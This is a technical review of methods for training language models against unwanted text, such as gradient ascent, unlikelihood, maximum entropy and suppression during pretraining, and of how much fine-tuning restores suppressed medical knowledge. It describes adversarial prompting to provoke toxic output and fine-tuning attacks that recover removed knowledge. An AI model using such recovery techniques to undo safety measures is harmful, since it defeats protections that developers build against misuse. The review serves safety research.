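An untrained model gives every token a probability close to 1/N. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the ascent gradient on the observed token is then 0.99997, almost its largest possible value. The maximum entropy gradient is close to zero in either form, because the model's predictions are already nearly uniform, and unlikelihood also has little effect. Maximum entropy starts to have an effect only after ordinary training has made the predictions less uniform.

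A large gradient isn't necessarily useful. Glarou and Jaggi note, citing earlier research, that language models early in pretraining predict mainly from simple statistics such as how common each token is. At that stage, gradient ascent on a medical article lowers the probability of "the" and "of" because they occur so often, and the model has no knowledge of heparin to remove. Ordinary training then has to restore the common words. Glarou and Jaggi also targeted the untrained state more directly, by distilling a model of 113 million parameters towards its own untrained self on medical text, but this raised the recovery cost to only 1.04 times that of filtering alone.

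The effect of gradient size also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. AdamW, a common choice, divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so multiplying a loss by ten makes practically no difference, as Zhang and colleagues also mention. Muon, which Glarou and Jaggi use for their main models, goes further by giving the update to each weight matrix a standard size. If the optimiser keeps a separate history for suppression steps, a weak maximum entropy gradient can still produce a full-sized step. The objective then mainly determines the step's direction, including which tokens in a batch count most. Ascent gives the most weight to tokens the model already predicts badly, while unlikelihood favours those it still predicts well.

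### What happened in finished models

*SoK* (2025), a review of the field, traces gradient ascent to unlearning for classifiers, and Jang and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023. Papers usually credit gradient difference to one of two sources. *Unlearning as multi-task optimization* (Jin, Bu and colleagues, 2025) credits it to Liu and colleagues (2022), while Zhai and colleagues cite the TOFU benchmark (Maini and colleagues, 2024). In its plain form, gradient difference gives the forget loss and the retained loss equal weight.

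Much of the evidence about stability comes from TOFU, which consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them and compare the result with a model that never saw those authors. Zhang and colleagues found that ascent improved the match between the two models briefly and then collapsed. On the 1 per cent task, the match was best at the sixth gradient step and deteriorated drastically afterwards. On the larger tasks, ascent never reached their threshold for meaningful forgetting. Adding a loss on retained data didn't prevent the decline. Stopping early would help, but they saw no pattern in when to stop.

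Ascent can also fail on a larger forget set. *Get Confused Cautiously* reports an attempt to erase 15,000 memorised 200-token passages from the GPT-Neo models. Ascent and gradient difference both reduced memorisation to about zero, but left the models unusable. After gradient difference, the 125-million-parameter model mostly repeated itself, and its score on a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text fell from 0.70 to 0.02. With the paper's entropy method the score was 0.61, but the model could still reproduce a good deal of the memorised text, and the method updated only two blocks of the network. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

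Yuan and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, since they paired each forget loss with the same ordinary loss on retained data. They tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people:

| | Original model | Gradient difference | Maximum entropy with retained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting (higher is better) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Usefulness on other people | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
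| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.70 |

Gradient difference and maximum entropy produced about the same amount of forgetting, but gradient difference did far more damage elsewhere. TriviaQA scores fell, possibly because its short questions and answers look like the forget set.

More recent results are less one-sided. In a TOFU comparison by Zhai and colleagues, gradient difference reduced the fluency of Llama-2-7B from 0.86 to 0.23, but that of Llama-3.1-8B only from 0.85 to 0.80. A method that maximises entropy over the whole vocabulary also harmed the older model, reducing its fluency to 0.48, but did slightly better than gradient difference on the newer one. Gradient ascent is well known to destabilise finished models, but the severity varies a lot with the model and the settings, and a bounded objective doesn't reliably prevent damage.

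None of these experiments tested whether an attacker could recover the knowledge by fine-tuning the model, so they are evidence about side effects but not about resistance to such attacks.

### When forgetting and learning pull on the same weights

The damage to other abilities comes from shared weights. Let g_R be the gradient of the loss on retained text with respect to the weights, and g_F the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set. If the two point in similar directions, a step that improves the model on one text also improves it on the other. They usually do overlap, because a medical article and a gardening essay both need grammar. Gradient difference subtracts one from the other and moves the weights by

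−η(g_R − g_F)

where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this step changes the retained loss by −η(g_R·g_R − g_R·g_F). If the overlap g_R·g_F is larger than g_R·g_R, the retained loss rises, although the objective contains a term meant to lower it.

The step is likely to raise the retained loss when g_F is much longer than g_R. Suppose g_R has length 1, g_F has length 5, and the angle between them is 60 degrees. Then g_R·g_R is 1 and g_R·g_F is 2.5, so the step raises the retained loss by 1.5η. Gradient ascent tends to create this imbalance because g_F stays large as the model gets worse on the forget set, while g_R stays modest on text the model predicts well.

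Jin and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its own length before subtracting. In the example, the overlap between the two unit-length gradients is 0.5, and the retained loss falls by 0.5η. Because the overlap of two vectors of length 1 cannot exceed 1, a sufficiently small step lowers the retained loss and raises the forget loss whatever the original lengths, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. They report that this rule, combined with an automatic choice of learning rate, gave 40 per cent higher usefulness on TOFU with Llama-2-7B at a comparable level of forgetting.

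Other methods handle the conflict by changing the gradient's direction, the parameters it updates, or the step size. *GRU* (2025) uses projection to correct the direction when unlearning and retention conflict, and warns that gradient difference alone can still harm retention badly. *SoK* describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for general use and applies gradient ascent only to those tied to the forget set. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes smaller steps on the forget set than on the retained data.

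Normalising can't remove the overlap between medicine and biology. If predicting medical text and predicting biology text require largely the same features, any step that makes the model worse at medicine through those features also makes it somewhat worse at biology.

### Alternating the steps

Glarou and Jaggi never add the two losses together. Their training program takes 50 ordinary steps on the filtered corpus for every ascent step on a batch of medical documents, and repeats this throughout pretraining. Yet the procedure is a form of gradient difference. Let P be the number of ordinary steps per suppression step, and let c be the suppression strength, the factor by which the suppression step's learning rate exceeds the ordinary one. With plain gradient descent and small steps, one full cycle changes the weights by approximately

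−ηP(g_R − (c/P)·g_F)

where g_R is the average over the P ordinary steps. In most of the main runs c is 5 and P is 50, so the forget gradient has a weight of 0.1 rather than the 1 of standard gradient difference. The suppression steps are large but rare. The finished-model experiments gave ascent much more weight, and Glarou and Jaggi's models see about 16 million tokens of ordinary text between one ascent step and the next. That may be why plain ascent works in their setting, where it outperformed maximum entropy, despite its record in finished models.

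*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* also argues that gradient ascent doesn't undo training, because a model reaches its final weights through many steps taken from different positions, and ascending from the final weights doesn't retrace them. This objection is much weaker for suppression during pretraining on a filtered corpus, where there is little to retrace because the model never took ordinary training steps on the documents it is trained against.

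Alternating also differs from summing in ways that the approximation leaves out. In a summed step, opposing parts of the two gradients cancel before the weights change. In an alternating scheme, the ascent step takes full effect, and the ordinary steps then restore whatever the retained text needs. Since the filter has removed most medical text, these steps should restore grammar and general vocabulary much more than pharmacology. Glarou and Jaggi suggest something similar when they describe the two objectives as complementary, with suppression opposing medical predictions without specifying replacements and pretraining supporting useful predictions everywhere else. Zhang and colleagues found that a moderately heavier retained loss improved both forgetting and usefulness in finished models. They conjectured that the retained loss might preserve sentence structure while the forget loss removes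 particular facts.

If the ordinary steps already repair the damage from suppression, a separate retained loss inside each suppression step should be redundant. Glarou and Jaggi tested this at 113 million parameters, using distillation towards an early checkpoint as the suppression objective. Adding the retained loss left the general loss unchanged and moved the recovery cost only from 1.42 to 1.43 times that of filtering, but each suppression step took as much compute as 3⅓ ordinary steps instead of one, so they dropped it. The test used one fine-tuning seed and a milder objective than ascent, so it only suggests that the retained loss is also redundant in the main runs.

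The optimiser also affects what the model learns. With a summed loss, AdamW or Muon receives only the combined gradient, so the retained term dominates as the forget term's gradient fades. Glarou and Jaggi keep separate optimiser histories for ascent and ordinary steps, so the optimiser rescales the ascent gradient separately, much as Jin and colleagues normalise each gradient. This prevents a large ascent gradient from swamping the ordinary one. It should also make unlikelihood and maximum entropy less self-limiting, since an optimiser with a separate history for the forget term can scale its fading gradient back up.

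## What did earlier attempts to train against unwanted text find?

Three years before DETER, researchers used unlikelihood loss to penalise unwanted text during pretraining, although they wanted to improve models' behaviour rather than limit their knowledge. One of these experiments showed serious damage to general ability, and it may be the one the Alignment Forum commenter half remembered.

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) introduced unlikelihood training to stop language models from repeating themselves. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) explains that the token-level version penalises words that have already appeared in the passage, and warns that this can make irrelevant tokens more likely.

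### Five ways to use a bad example

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied unlikelihood training to pretraining from scratch in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They wanted models that wouldn't produce offensive comments, personal information or badly formatted code. They expected that filtering out such text would weaken a model, and hoped the model could learn from it without imitating it.

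An automatic scorer rated every sentence, or every line of code. For toxicity, the scorer was a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. For personal information, it was a program that counts names, addresses, phone numbers and the like. For code, a checker counted violations of PEP8, the style guide for the Python language. The researchers compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives:

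- Filtering drops the documents with the worst average scores and repeats the others until the token budget runs out.
- Conditional training puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence and then trains normally on everything. To get well-behaved text, the user starts the model off with the "good" marker.
- Unlikelihood trains normally on good sentences and penalises every token in the bad ones.
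- Reward-weighted regression trains on all sentences but gives the bad ones less weight.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same, except that the weight depends on how a sentence's score compares with the score the model itself predicted.

The two regression methods come from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scored records of past behaviour. Both reduced unwanted output only slightly. With the reward-weighted settings for toxicity, a sentence that the classifier scores as certainly toxic still gets 37 per cent of the weight of a harmless one, so the model keeps learning to produce it.

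All the models used the GPT-2 small architecture, with 124 million parameters, and a training set of 3.32 billion tokens. To measure unwanted output, the researchers generated 4,096 samples from each model and ran the same scorers on them. Their main measure of capability was the KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model. They generated text with GPT-3 and measured how much less probability each small model assigned to it than GPT-3 did. They point out that this measure favours ordinary pretraining, because GPT-3 was trained that way. They therefore also tested the models on LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage; HumanEval, a set of programming problems; and GLUE, a group of language-understanding tasks on which they fine-tuned each model.

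### Where unlikelihood fell

Conditional training offered the best overall trade-off. It cut the samples' average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 with little loss of capability. Unlikelihood training gave a different result on each of the three tasks.

Unlikelihood training was very good at preventing offensive output. The researchers had another language model write prompts meant to provoke offensive replies, over ten rounds, using the most successful prompts from each round as examples for the next. The best prompt against each model produced replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 for the ordinary model, 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood. But the unlikelihood model had very low accuracy on LAMBADA, so some of its good behaviour may reflect a general loss of ability.

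On personal information, unlikelihood matched ordinary pretraining on LAMBADA but reduced leaks only slightly, and it was the least robust method against hostile prompts. One possible reason it did so little, which Korbak and colleagues don't test, is that unlikelihood penalises a token in proportion to the probability the model gives it. Any particular stranger's surname usually has a low probability, so penalising it has almost no effect, and the model remains just as likely to produce some surname. On code, unlikelihood slightly reduced style violations but had the lowest HumanEval scores of any method.

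The GLUE averages put numbers on the damage:

| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A model with random weights, fine-tuned on the same tasks, averaged 53.4. Ordinary pretraining therefore added 18.7 points, and training against toxic text lost 3.3 of them, or a little over a sixth. The regression methods look even worse on toxicity, but their objectives may not be the cause. Their batches were sixteen times as large as the other methods' batches, so they made far fewer updates on the same amount of text. Unlikelihood and filtering used the same batch size and learning rate as ordinary pretraining, which makes those comparisons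 more trustworthy.

The damage also varied by task. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the score was 89.0 after ordinary pretraining and 81.9 after unlikelihood training, a drop of 7.1 points. The score for judging how similar two sentences are fell by the same amount, but the score for spotting duplicate questions fell by less than one point. Filtering lowered the SST-2 score by only 1.8 points. Insults are emotional language, so it makes sense that training against them would harm a model's grasp of sentiment more than leaving them out.

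Part of the damage may come from a strict toxicity threshold. Korbak and colleagues report a threshold of 0.00078 for unlikelihood training, so it presumably penalised any sentence with more than a 0.08 per cent estimated chance of being toxic, and many of those sentences must have been harmless.

The paper's better-known conclusion is about when to intervene. The researchers also switched some models from ordinary pretraining to the new objectives partway through. Conditional training lowered the average score for personal information to 0.0013 when used from the start, compared with 0.0018 when used only for the second half. Under hostile prompting, the model trained conditionally throughout was as leaky after ten rounds as a model switched late was after one. These results support intervening early, but the strongest evidence is for conditional training. The best-known successor, *Safety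 Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), also relied on labels and data rather than a penalty. It combined filtering, harmfulness tags and rewritten versions of harmful web pages, and reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent.

### Penalising words without hiding them

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, wanted a model that could recognise abusive text, as a content moderator must, without generating it. Their method, SLUNG, labels each token as high-risk or low-risk and trains the model normally on the low-risk ones. For high-risk tokens, it applies either no loss (the masked version) or an unlikelihood penalty.

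The high-risk tokens stay in the context in both versions. If someone writes an insult online and the next person replies, "That was uncalled for," SLUNG trains the model to predict the reply but not to produce the insult. The insult helps predict the reply, so training still pushes the model to learn what the insult means.

The researchers couldn't afford to pretrain a model from scratch, so they started from checkpoint 737 of 738 of OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining with about 212 million tokens of Reddit text mixed in. All of the Reddit documents had failed the toxicity filter for Dolma, OLMo's original corpus, but when a classifier sorted their sentences, it labeled only 34 million tokens as definitely toxic. It labeled another 81 million as possibly toxic and 97 million as harmless.

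The table shows the treatment of each kind of text and the resulting perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Possibly toxic text | Definitely toxic text | Perplexity on Dolma | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless Reddit text only | Left out | Left out | 10.82 | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | Normal loss | Normal loss | 10.83 | 17.41 |
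| Masked SLUNG | No loss | No loss | 10.82 | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Normal loss | Penalty | 10.83 | 17.91 |

The cleanest comparison is between the toxic baseline and unlikelihood SLUNG, since these models differ only in how they were trained on the definitely toxic text. The penalty made no difference on Dolma, but it raised the loss on harmless Reddit text by about 0.03 nats per token, even though it applied to less than 1 per cent of the training tokens. The penalised model still predicted Reddit text better than the original OLMo (perplexity 18.78), so it had learned from the new text, but less than it could have.

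Wang and colleagues had first tried penalising the possibly toxic sentences too, but this slightly degraded the model. That fits the suspicion about the strict threshold in the earlier study, since a classifier's mistakes do more harm under a penalty than under masking.

The researchers measured understanding by training a simple classifier on each model's final activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The classifier worked better on both versions of SLUNG than on the toxic baseline, and both versions produced much less toxic text when given provocative openings. The advantage remained after ordinary instruction tuning. Training on the harmless Reddit sentences alone didn't improve recognition, so the models seem to have needed the toxic text in their context. In shorter runs with between 20 and 320 million toxic tokens, masking benefited more from the larger amounts than unlikelihood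 did, though these runs used only one random seed.

### A model can know what it never says

A smaller experiment by the same group shows most clearly why a model that doesn't output certain information can still have learned it. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers in TOFU, the collection of questions about invented authors, with only the authors' names flagged as high-risk, and then asked the model the questions.

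| Model | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, no fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untouched model produces names so often because it copies them from the questions. The unlikelihood model almost never produces one, yet it answers more than a fifth of the questions fully correctly. When the researchers asked what the invented author Roshni Rahman is best known for, it correctly answered that "she" is best known for chick lit.

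For toxicity or copyright this is a success, because the harm lies in the text that a model writes. The developer wants a model that understands insults but doesn't write them. For hazardous knowledge it would be a failure, because somebody who wants to build a weapon can use whatever the model understands. A developer gains little if the model avoids the name of a pathogen but still answers questions about it. In the medical example, a model might never write "protamine" and still reply "yes" when a user asks whether protamine reverses a heparin overdose. In their account of earlier work, Glarou and Jaggi also distinguish steering what a model generates from stopping it from acquiring a field of knowledge.

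The distinction also changes which methods are useful. Conditional training, which did best in the comparison by Korbak and colleagues, still teaches the model to write toxic text fluently when the "bad" marker comes first. Wang and colleagues object that anyone who holds the weights could exploit that marker. A model conditionally trained against medical text would still learn the medicine and would only withhold it by default.

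The TOFU training penalised the names but taught the facts around them in the ordinary way, so the model would be expected to learn those facts. The result therefore doesn't show that a penalised fact survives the penalty. It does point to a risk in token-level suppression, in which "protamine" gets a penalty while the rest of the sentence about heparin gets normal training. Rathi and Radford raise a similar concern about masking, since a model that can still see the medical words may learn something about them from their surroundings. Glarou and Jaggi's main experiments mostly avoid this problem, because the filter removes the whole document and the ascent step trains against all of it.

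### Do the costs carry over?

Training against unwanted text probably does the most damage in neighbouring subjects. Among the GLUE tasks, training against insults most harmed sentiment analysis and sentence similarity. A penalty on toxic Reddit text harmed performance on other Reddit text but not on Dolma. When medicine was the unwanted subject in Glarou and Jaggi's models, biology suffered more than general subjects at every size.

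The amount of damage is harder to transfer to medicine, where it could be larger or smaller. Insults have little to do with most of what a model needs to know. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) varied the share of pretraining text from the forum 4chan, and accuracy on the MMLU exam questions was 31.2 per cent with none of it and 32.8 per cent when it made up a fifth of the corpus. Medicine shares far more with subjects that the developer wants to keep, so training against it could do more damage. But Glarou and Jaggi's method could also do less damage than that of Korbak and colleagues, who applied their penalty throughout training to every sentence over a strict threshold, often in the middle of a document from which the model was also learning normally. Glarou and Jaggi use suppression steps rarely and choose the documents more carefully. On labelled test documents, 94 per cent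 of those above their cut-off were medical. The 3.3-point loss on GLUE is therefore a reason to check for damage, but a poor estimate of how much damage suppressing medicine would do.

Neither study used gradient difference or maximum entropy, and neither measured how much fine-tuning would restore what the model was trained against. The adversary in the toxicity experiments could only send prompts and couldn't fine-tune the model. Korbak and colleagues switched one model back to ordinary training halfway through, but that model had used conditional training rather than unlikelihood. Wang and colleagues did instruction tuning with ordinary instructions, not with data meant to restore the unwanted text. An unlikelihood model that resists ten rounds of hostile prompts might still start swearing after a few fine-tuning steps on the comments it was trained against, but neither group tested this.

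Models that have seen little abuse can be bad at dealing with it, but a similar problem seems not to arise when knowledge is removed. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), filtering out toxic text raised the loss by 7 per cent on the least toxic documents and 34 per cent on the most toxic ones, and it made a toxicity classifier built on the model slightly worse. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) repeats the objection that simple filtering leaves a model unable to handle unsafe inputs. By analogy, a model that knows no medicine might not know when to refuse a medical question. But when Rathi and Radford tested this, their token-filtered models generalised better from refusal training than the unfiltered one, which suggests that a model needs to know much less about medicine to recognise a medical question than to answer it.

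## How much target knowledge did suppression during pretraining remove?

The earlier studies did not test whether fine-tuning brings the unwanted material back, which is the most important test for released weights. Glarou and Jaggi tested this on models they had trained against medicine throughout pretraining. Restoring medical performance took 3 times as much text after suppression as after filtering alone in their smallest model, and 20 times as much in their largest. It is much less clear that suppression removed any knowledge, and even the most resistant model regained medical performance after about 2 million tokens of medical text.

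### How the experiment worked

The models were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational value. Rathi and Radford had used the same collection because models trained on ordinary web text did badly on medical benchmarks even at 1.8 billion parameters, so there would have been little knowledge to remove.

To find the medical pages, Glarou and Jaggi used a language model to sort 50,000 random documents into five classes: medical, veterinary, molecular biology, the biology of whole organisms, and everything else. They instructed it to classify each document by its subject rather than its vocabulary. Diagnosis, drugs, human anatomy and virology counted as medical, while psychology, public health and childcare didn't. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and scored the whole corpus with it.

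The looser of the two cut-offs removes the most medical 20 per cent of tokens from the corpus. In a labelled test sample, it caught 99 per cent of the medical documents, but more than half of what it removed wasn't medical. The stricter cut-off, which puts only the top 5 per cent in the forget set, misses about half of the medical documents. The looser cut-off still removes most of those, so the model is neither trained on them nor trained directly against them.

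Suppression ran throughout pretraining, with one gradient-ascent step for every 50 ordinary steps and a strength of 5 (3 in the largest model). The four models had 113, 224, 521 and 1,030 million parameters. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of compute, which gave the largest model about 20.6 billion tokens. If its suppression batches were as large as its ordinary ones, it also underwent gradient ascent on about 400 million tokens of medical text.

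Four other models at each size serve as comparisons. The first is the unfiltered model. The second is the filtered model, which trained on the same text as the suppressed model but without the ascent steps. The third used Rathi and Radford's token filtering, at a rate that gave it a similar general loss. The fourth is a filtered model to which Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU after pretraining.

They gave RMU a fair chance by running it on as much medical text as suppression had processed, searching over many settings, and keeping the version that took the most fine-tuning to undo, even where it did more general damage than suppression. They also started from a model already pretrained without most medical text. That probably explains why RMU did slightly better than filtering here, although Rathi and Radford had found it weaker than filtering whole documents.

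### Before any fine-tuning

On four sets of medical questions, including Indian entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, suppression raised the task loss above the unfiltered model's by 3.94, 4.19, 4.79 and 4.09 nats, from the smallest model to the largest. Filtering alone raised it by 1.24 to 1.39 nats. With an increase of 4 nats, each token of the correct answer typically gets about a fiftieth of the probability that the unfiltered model gives it. After filtering alone, it gets about a quarter.

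By this measure, suppression and RMU both look very effective, and RMU matched or exceeded suppression at the two largest model sizes. At the end of training, the 521-million-parameter models were at +5.33 nats with suppression and +5.35 with RMU. Testing only the finished models would give no reason to prefer one method to the other.

### After fine-tuning

The two methods differed as soon as fine-tuning began. The table shows how many tokens of PubMed articles each model needed to recover the target knowledge. The last column gives the number for suppression as a share of the model's pretraining tokens, calculated using the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

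| Parameters | Filtering (million tokens) | RMU (million tokens) | Suppression (million tokens) | Suppression relative to filtering | Suppression, share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05× | 0.017% |
| 224M | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07× | 0.010% |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53× | 0.015% |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36× | 0.010% |

Undoing RMU took 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing filtering, and undoing token filtering took 1.3 to 2.2 times as many. At 521 million parameters, RMU and suppression had the same medical task loss before the attack, but suppression took ten times as much text to undo as RMU.

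Timing seems to matter a great deal. Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to a finished model of the same size, using the same loss and documents but adding a penalty for drifting from its original predictions on retained text. At a similar general loss, this raised the recovery cost by only about 5 per cent, compared with 13.5 times for ascent during pretraining. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two methods protect other knowledge differently, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

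The factor of 20 is somewhat uncertain because the largest filtered model, which supplies the denominator, catches up within two or three updates. One update more or less would change the ratio noticeably. The absolute token counts are less sensitive. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of tokens needed for recovery rose from 0.39 to 2.09 million with suppression and fell slightly with filtering.

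Suppression clearly gets stronger with scale relative to filtering, but relative to the size of the training run it stays roughly constant. The fine-tuning needed to recover the suppressed knowledge stays between 0.010 and 0.017 per cent of pretraining, with no upward trend, while the share for filtering falls about twelvefold. The trend rests on one pretraining run per method at each size. Glarou and Jaggi repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds, but these changed only the order of the PubMed articles. A second set of pretrained models might not show the same jump between 224 and 521 million parameters.

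The protection is weak in absolute terms. About 2.09 million tokens is perhaps 1.6 million words, or fifteen to twenty books. That is about 1/200 of the medical text the ascent steps would have used, and PubMed's articles are easy to obtain. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small and that every method they tested eventually reached the unfiltered model's loss.

### What recovery leaves behind

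Reaching the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed isn't the same as learning medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also tested the models on benchmark questions at the moment when each first reached that loss. At 521 million parameters, the results were as follows, in nats above the unfiltered model:

| Method | Medical questions, before | Medical questions, after | General questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
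| Filtering | +1.37 | +1.54 | +0.15 |
| Token filtering | +2.64 | +2.34 | +0.31 |
| RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 | +0.16 |
| Suppression | +5.33 | +2.32 | +0.71 |

After fine-tuning, the filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed articles, which Glarou and Jaggi count as recovery, but it was slightly worse at medical questions than before. The gap in loss had been only 0.23 nats, and the fine-tuning text was about as long as a single book. The filtered model probably closed the gap by learning the standard headings and stock phrases of journal articles rather than by learning pharmacology. The unfiltered model had not been fine-tuned on this text when its loss was measured, so it lacked that advantage.

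Recovery cost measures how long a model must train before it predicts medical prose as well as an ordinary model that hasn't specialised in it. An attacker who wants correct answers to medical questions would need more than that, even if filtering were the model's only protection.

RMU's extra forgetting had nearly vanished by then, as expected if RMU had only disrupted the path from the knowledge to the output. Most of the suppressed model's extra deficit had also disappeared, but it was still 0.78 nats worse than the filtered model on medical questions. Part of that difference may have little to do with medicine, because the suppressed model was also 0.56 nats worse on general questions. It had trained on far more PubMed text by then, and narrow fine-tuning can make a model worse at everything else.

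After recovery, suppression left the two smaller models about 1.4 nats worse than filtering on medical questions and less than 0.3 nats worse on general ones. Subtracting the general gap from the medical one is crude, but it suggests that the remaining deficit is more specifically medical in these models than in the 521-million-parameter model. This is the opposite of the trend in how much training recovery takes. Glarou and Jaggi don't give the corresponding figures for the largest model.

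### Worse than guessing

PubMed losses before fine-tuning are a good reason to doubt that suppression simply removed knowledge. At the two largest model sizes, suppression raised the loss by 11.10 and 8.04 nats above the unfiltered model's, while filtering raised it by 0.23 and 0.21.

Comparing these with random guessing requires the vocabulary size and the unfiltered model's loss. Glarou and Jaggi don't name their tokenizer, but they follow the model design of Rathi and Radford, who used a tokenizer with about 100,000 tokens. If theirs is the same size, uniform guessing would give a loss of ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats. Rathi and Radford report a loss on medical text of 10.73 nats after RMU and about a third of that after token filtering, so an unfiltered model's loss is probably near 3 nats. That would put the suppressed models' losses at about 14 nats at 521 million parameters and 11 at 1,030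 million.

If so, the smaller model does considerably worse than chance. A loss of 14 nats means that it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one in a million, while a blind guess would give it one in 100,000. The larger model is about level with chance on average. It may not be equally unsure about every token, since an average of 11 nats could also come from a mixture of good predictions and confident mistakes.

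The filtered models trained on almost none of the medical documents, and their losses on PubMed rose by less than a quarter of a nat, so a lack of medical training can't account for the other 8 to 11 nats of the suppressed models' increase. The suppressed models learned to predict medical text badly on educational web pages and also did so on journal articles, so they must recognise medical text in a fairly general way.

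*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that gradient ascent can raise the loss either by lowering the score of the correct token or by raising the scores of others. In the second case, the network may still compute a fairly high score for "protamine" after "The antidote to a heparin overdose is", but compute higher scores for other words. Fine-tuning would then only have to lower those inflated scores to recover the answer.

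Extreme errors are also easy to notice. *LoTUS* (2025), a study of unlearning in image classifiers, repeats an earlier warning that making a model as wrong as possible on the forgotten data makes that data easier for an attacker to spot. An example of such an error is confidently labelling a cat as an aeroplane. In the suppressed language models, a loss of 14 nats would identify medical text fairly well.

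### Is it removal?

Suppression isn't unlearning by the strictest definition. In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose reserving the term for methods that delete the influence of a specified set of training data. Unlearning is exact if the resulting models have the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on the remaining data. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ slightly, in the weights or in behaviour.

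Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model is close to that reference because it never trained on the forget set, though the filter also removed a lot of other data. Judged by behaviour on PubMed, the suppressed model is therefore much further from having unlearned medicine than the filtered one. Yoon and colleagues likewise note that a lower benchmark score on the forgotten material isn't always better, because a model that never saw it may still give partly correct answers.

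This dispute is mainly about words. A developer who fears misuse has no reason to want the model to behave exactly like an ignorant one, and would be happy with a model that is harder to teach. Classifying the methods doesn't settle how much knowledge was removed, either. Yoon and colleagues count gradient ascent as suppression of outputs, whereas *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* groups it with methods intended to remove knowledge, because it changes the model's parameters. Both classifications cover methods applied to finished models, which have already learned the forget set.

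The target knowledge in Glarou and Jaggi's models can only have come from text that the filter missed, and there was probably a fair amount of it. If 45 per cent of the removed text was medical, medicine made up roughly 9 per cent of the corpus. The 1 per cent of medical text that the filter missed would then be about 20 million tokens for the largest model, or about ten times the number needed to undo the suppression. This rough estimate assumes that medical documents are about as long as others, and it leaves out medical remarks in documents on other subjects. Such remarks are common. Rathi and Radford's classifier found medical tokens in about 77 per cent of the documents in FineWeb-Edu.

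So there was target knowledge to remove, and suppression could have acted on it in several ways. It might have erased what the model learned from the stray text, or kept the model from learning it. It might have left that knowledge in place and taught the model to hide it by making bad predictions. Or it might have disrupted the features that any model needs to learn medicine, so that an attacker has to rebuild them first.

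Suppression during pretraining seems to do more than cover the knowledge. Its effect didn't disappear as quickly as RMU's, so it may change something in the model that methods applied after pretraining don't. This resistance doesn't seem to depend on a very large increase in loss. In a weaker version of the experiment at 113 million parameters, suppression raised the PubMed loss by only 0.47 nats, and recovery took 1.66 times as many tokens as after filtering. Gradient ascent on the finished model of 521 million parameters raised the loss by the same amount, but recovery took only about 1.05 times as many tokens as after filtering. RMU raised the loss at that size by more than 3 nats, and recovery took about 1.4 times as many. The models differ in size and the suppression result comes from a single fine-tuning run, but the PubMed loss is clearly a poor guide to how long recovery will take.

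The ascent steps could still be changing general language ability rather than medical knowledge. *Confess What You Know* (2026) examined gradient ascent on a forget set that mixed material the model had memorised with material it had never seen. The gradient from the unseen material overlapped with the gradient from retained data far more than the gradient from the memorised material did, and it caused most of the damage to the model's other abilities. Glarou and Jaggi's forget set consists entirely of documents that the model was never taught. Their ascent steps may therefore act largely on features that medicine shares with other subjects, while ordinary pretraining repairs the features that the retained text needs. The model would then be slow to learn medicine even if it had little medical knowledge to erase.

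### Tests that could tell the difference

Glarou and Jaggi did not analyse the models' internal representations. They list this as future work, and ask whether the methods differ in how much medical knowledge remains or in how the network organises medical and other knowledge.

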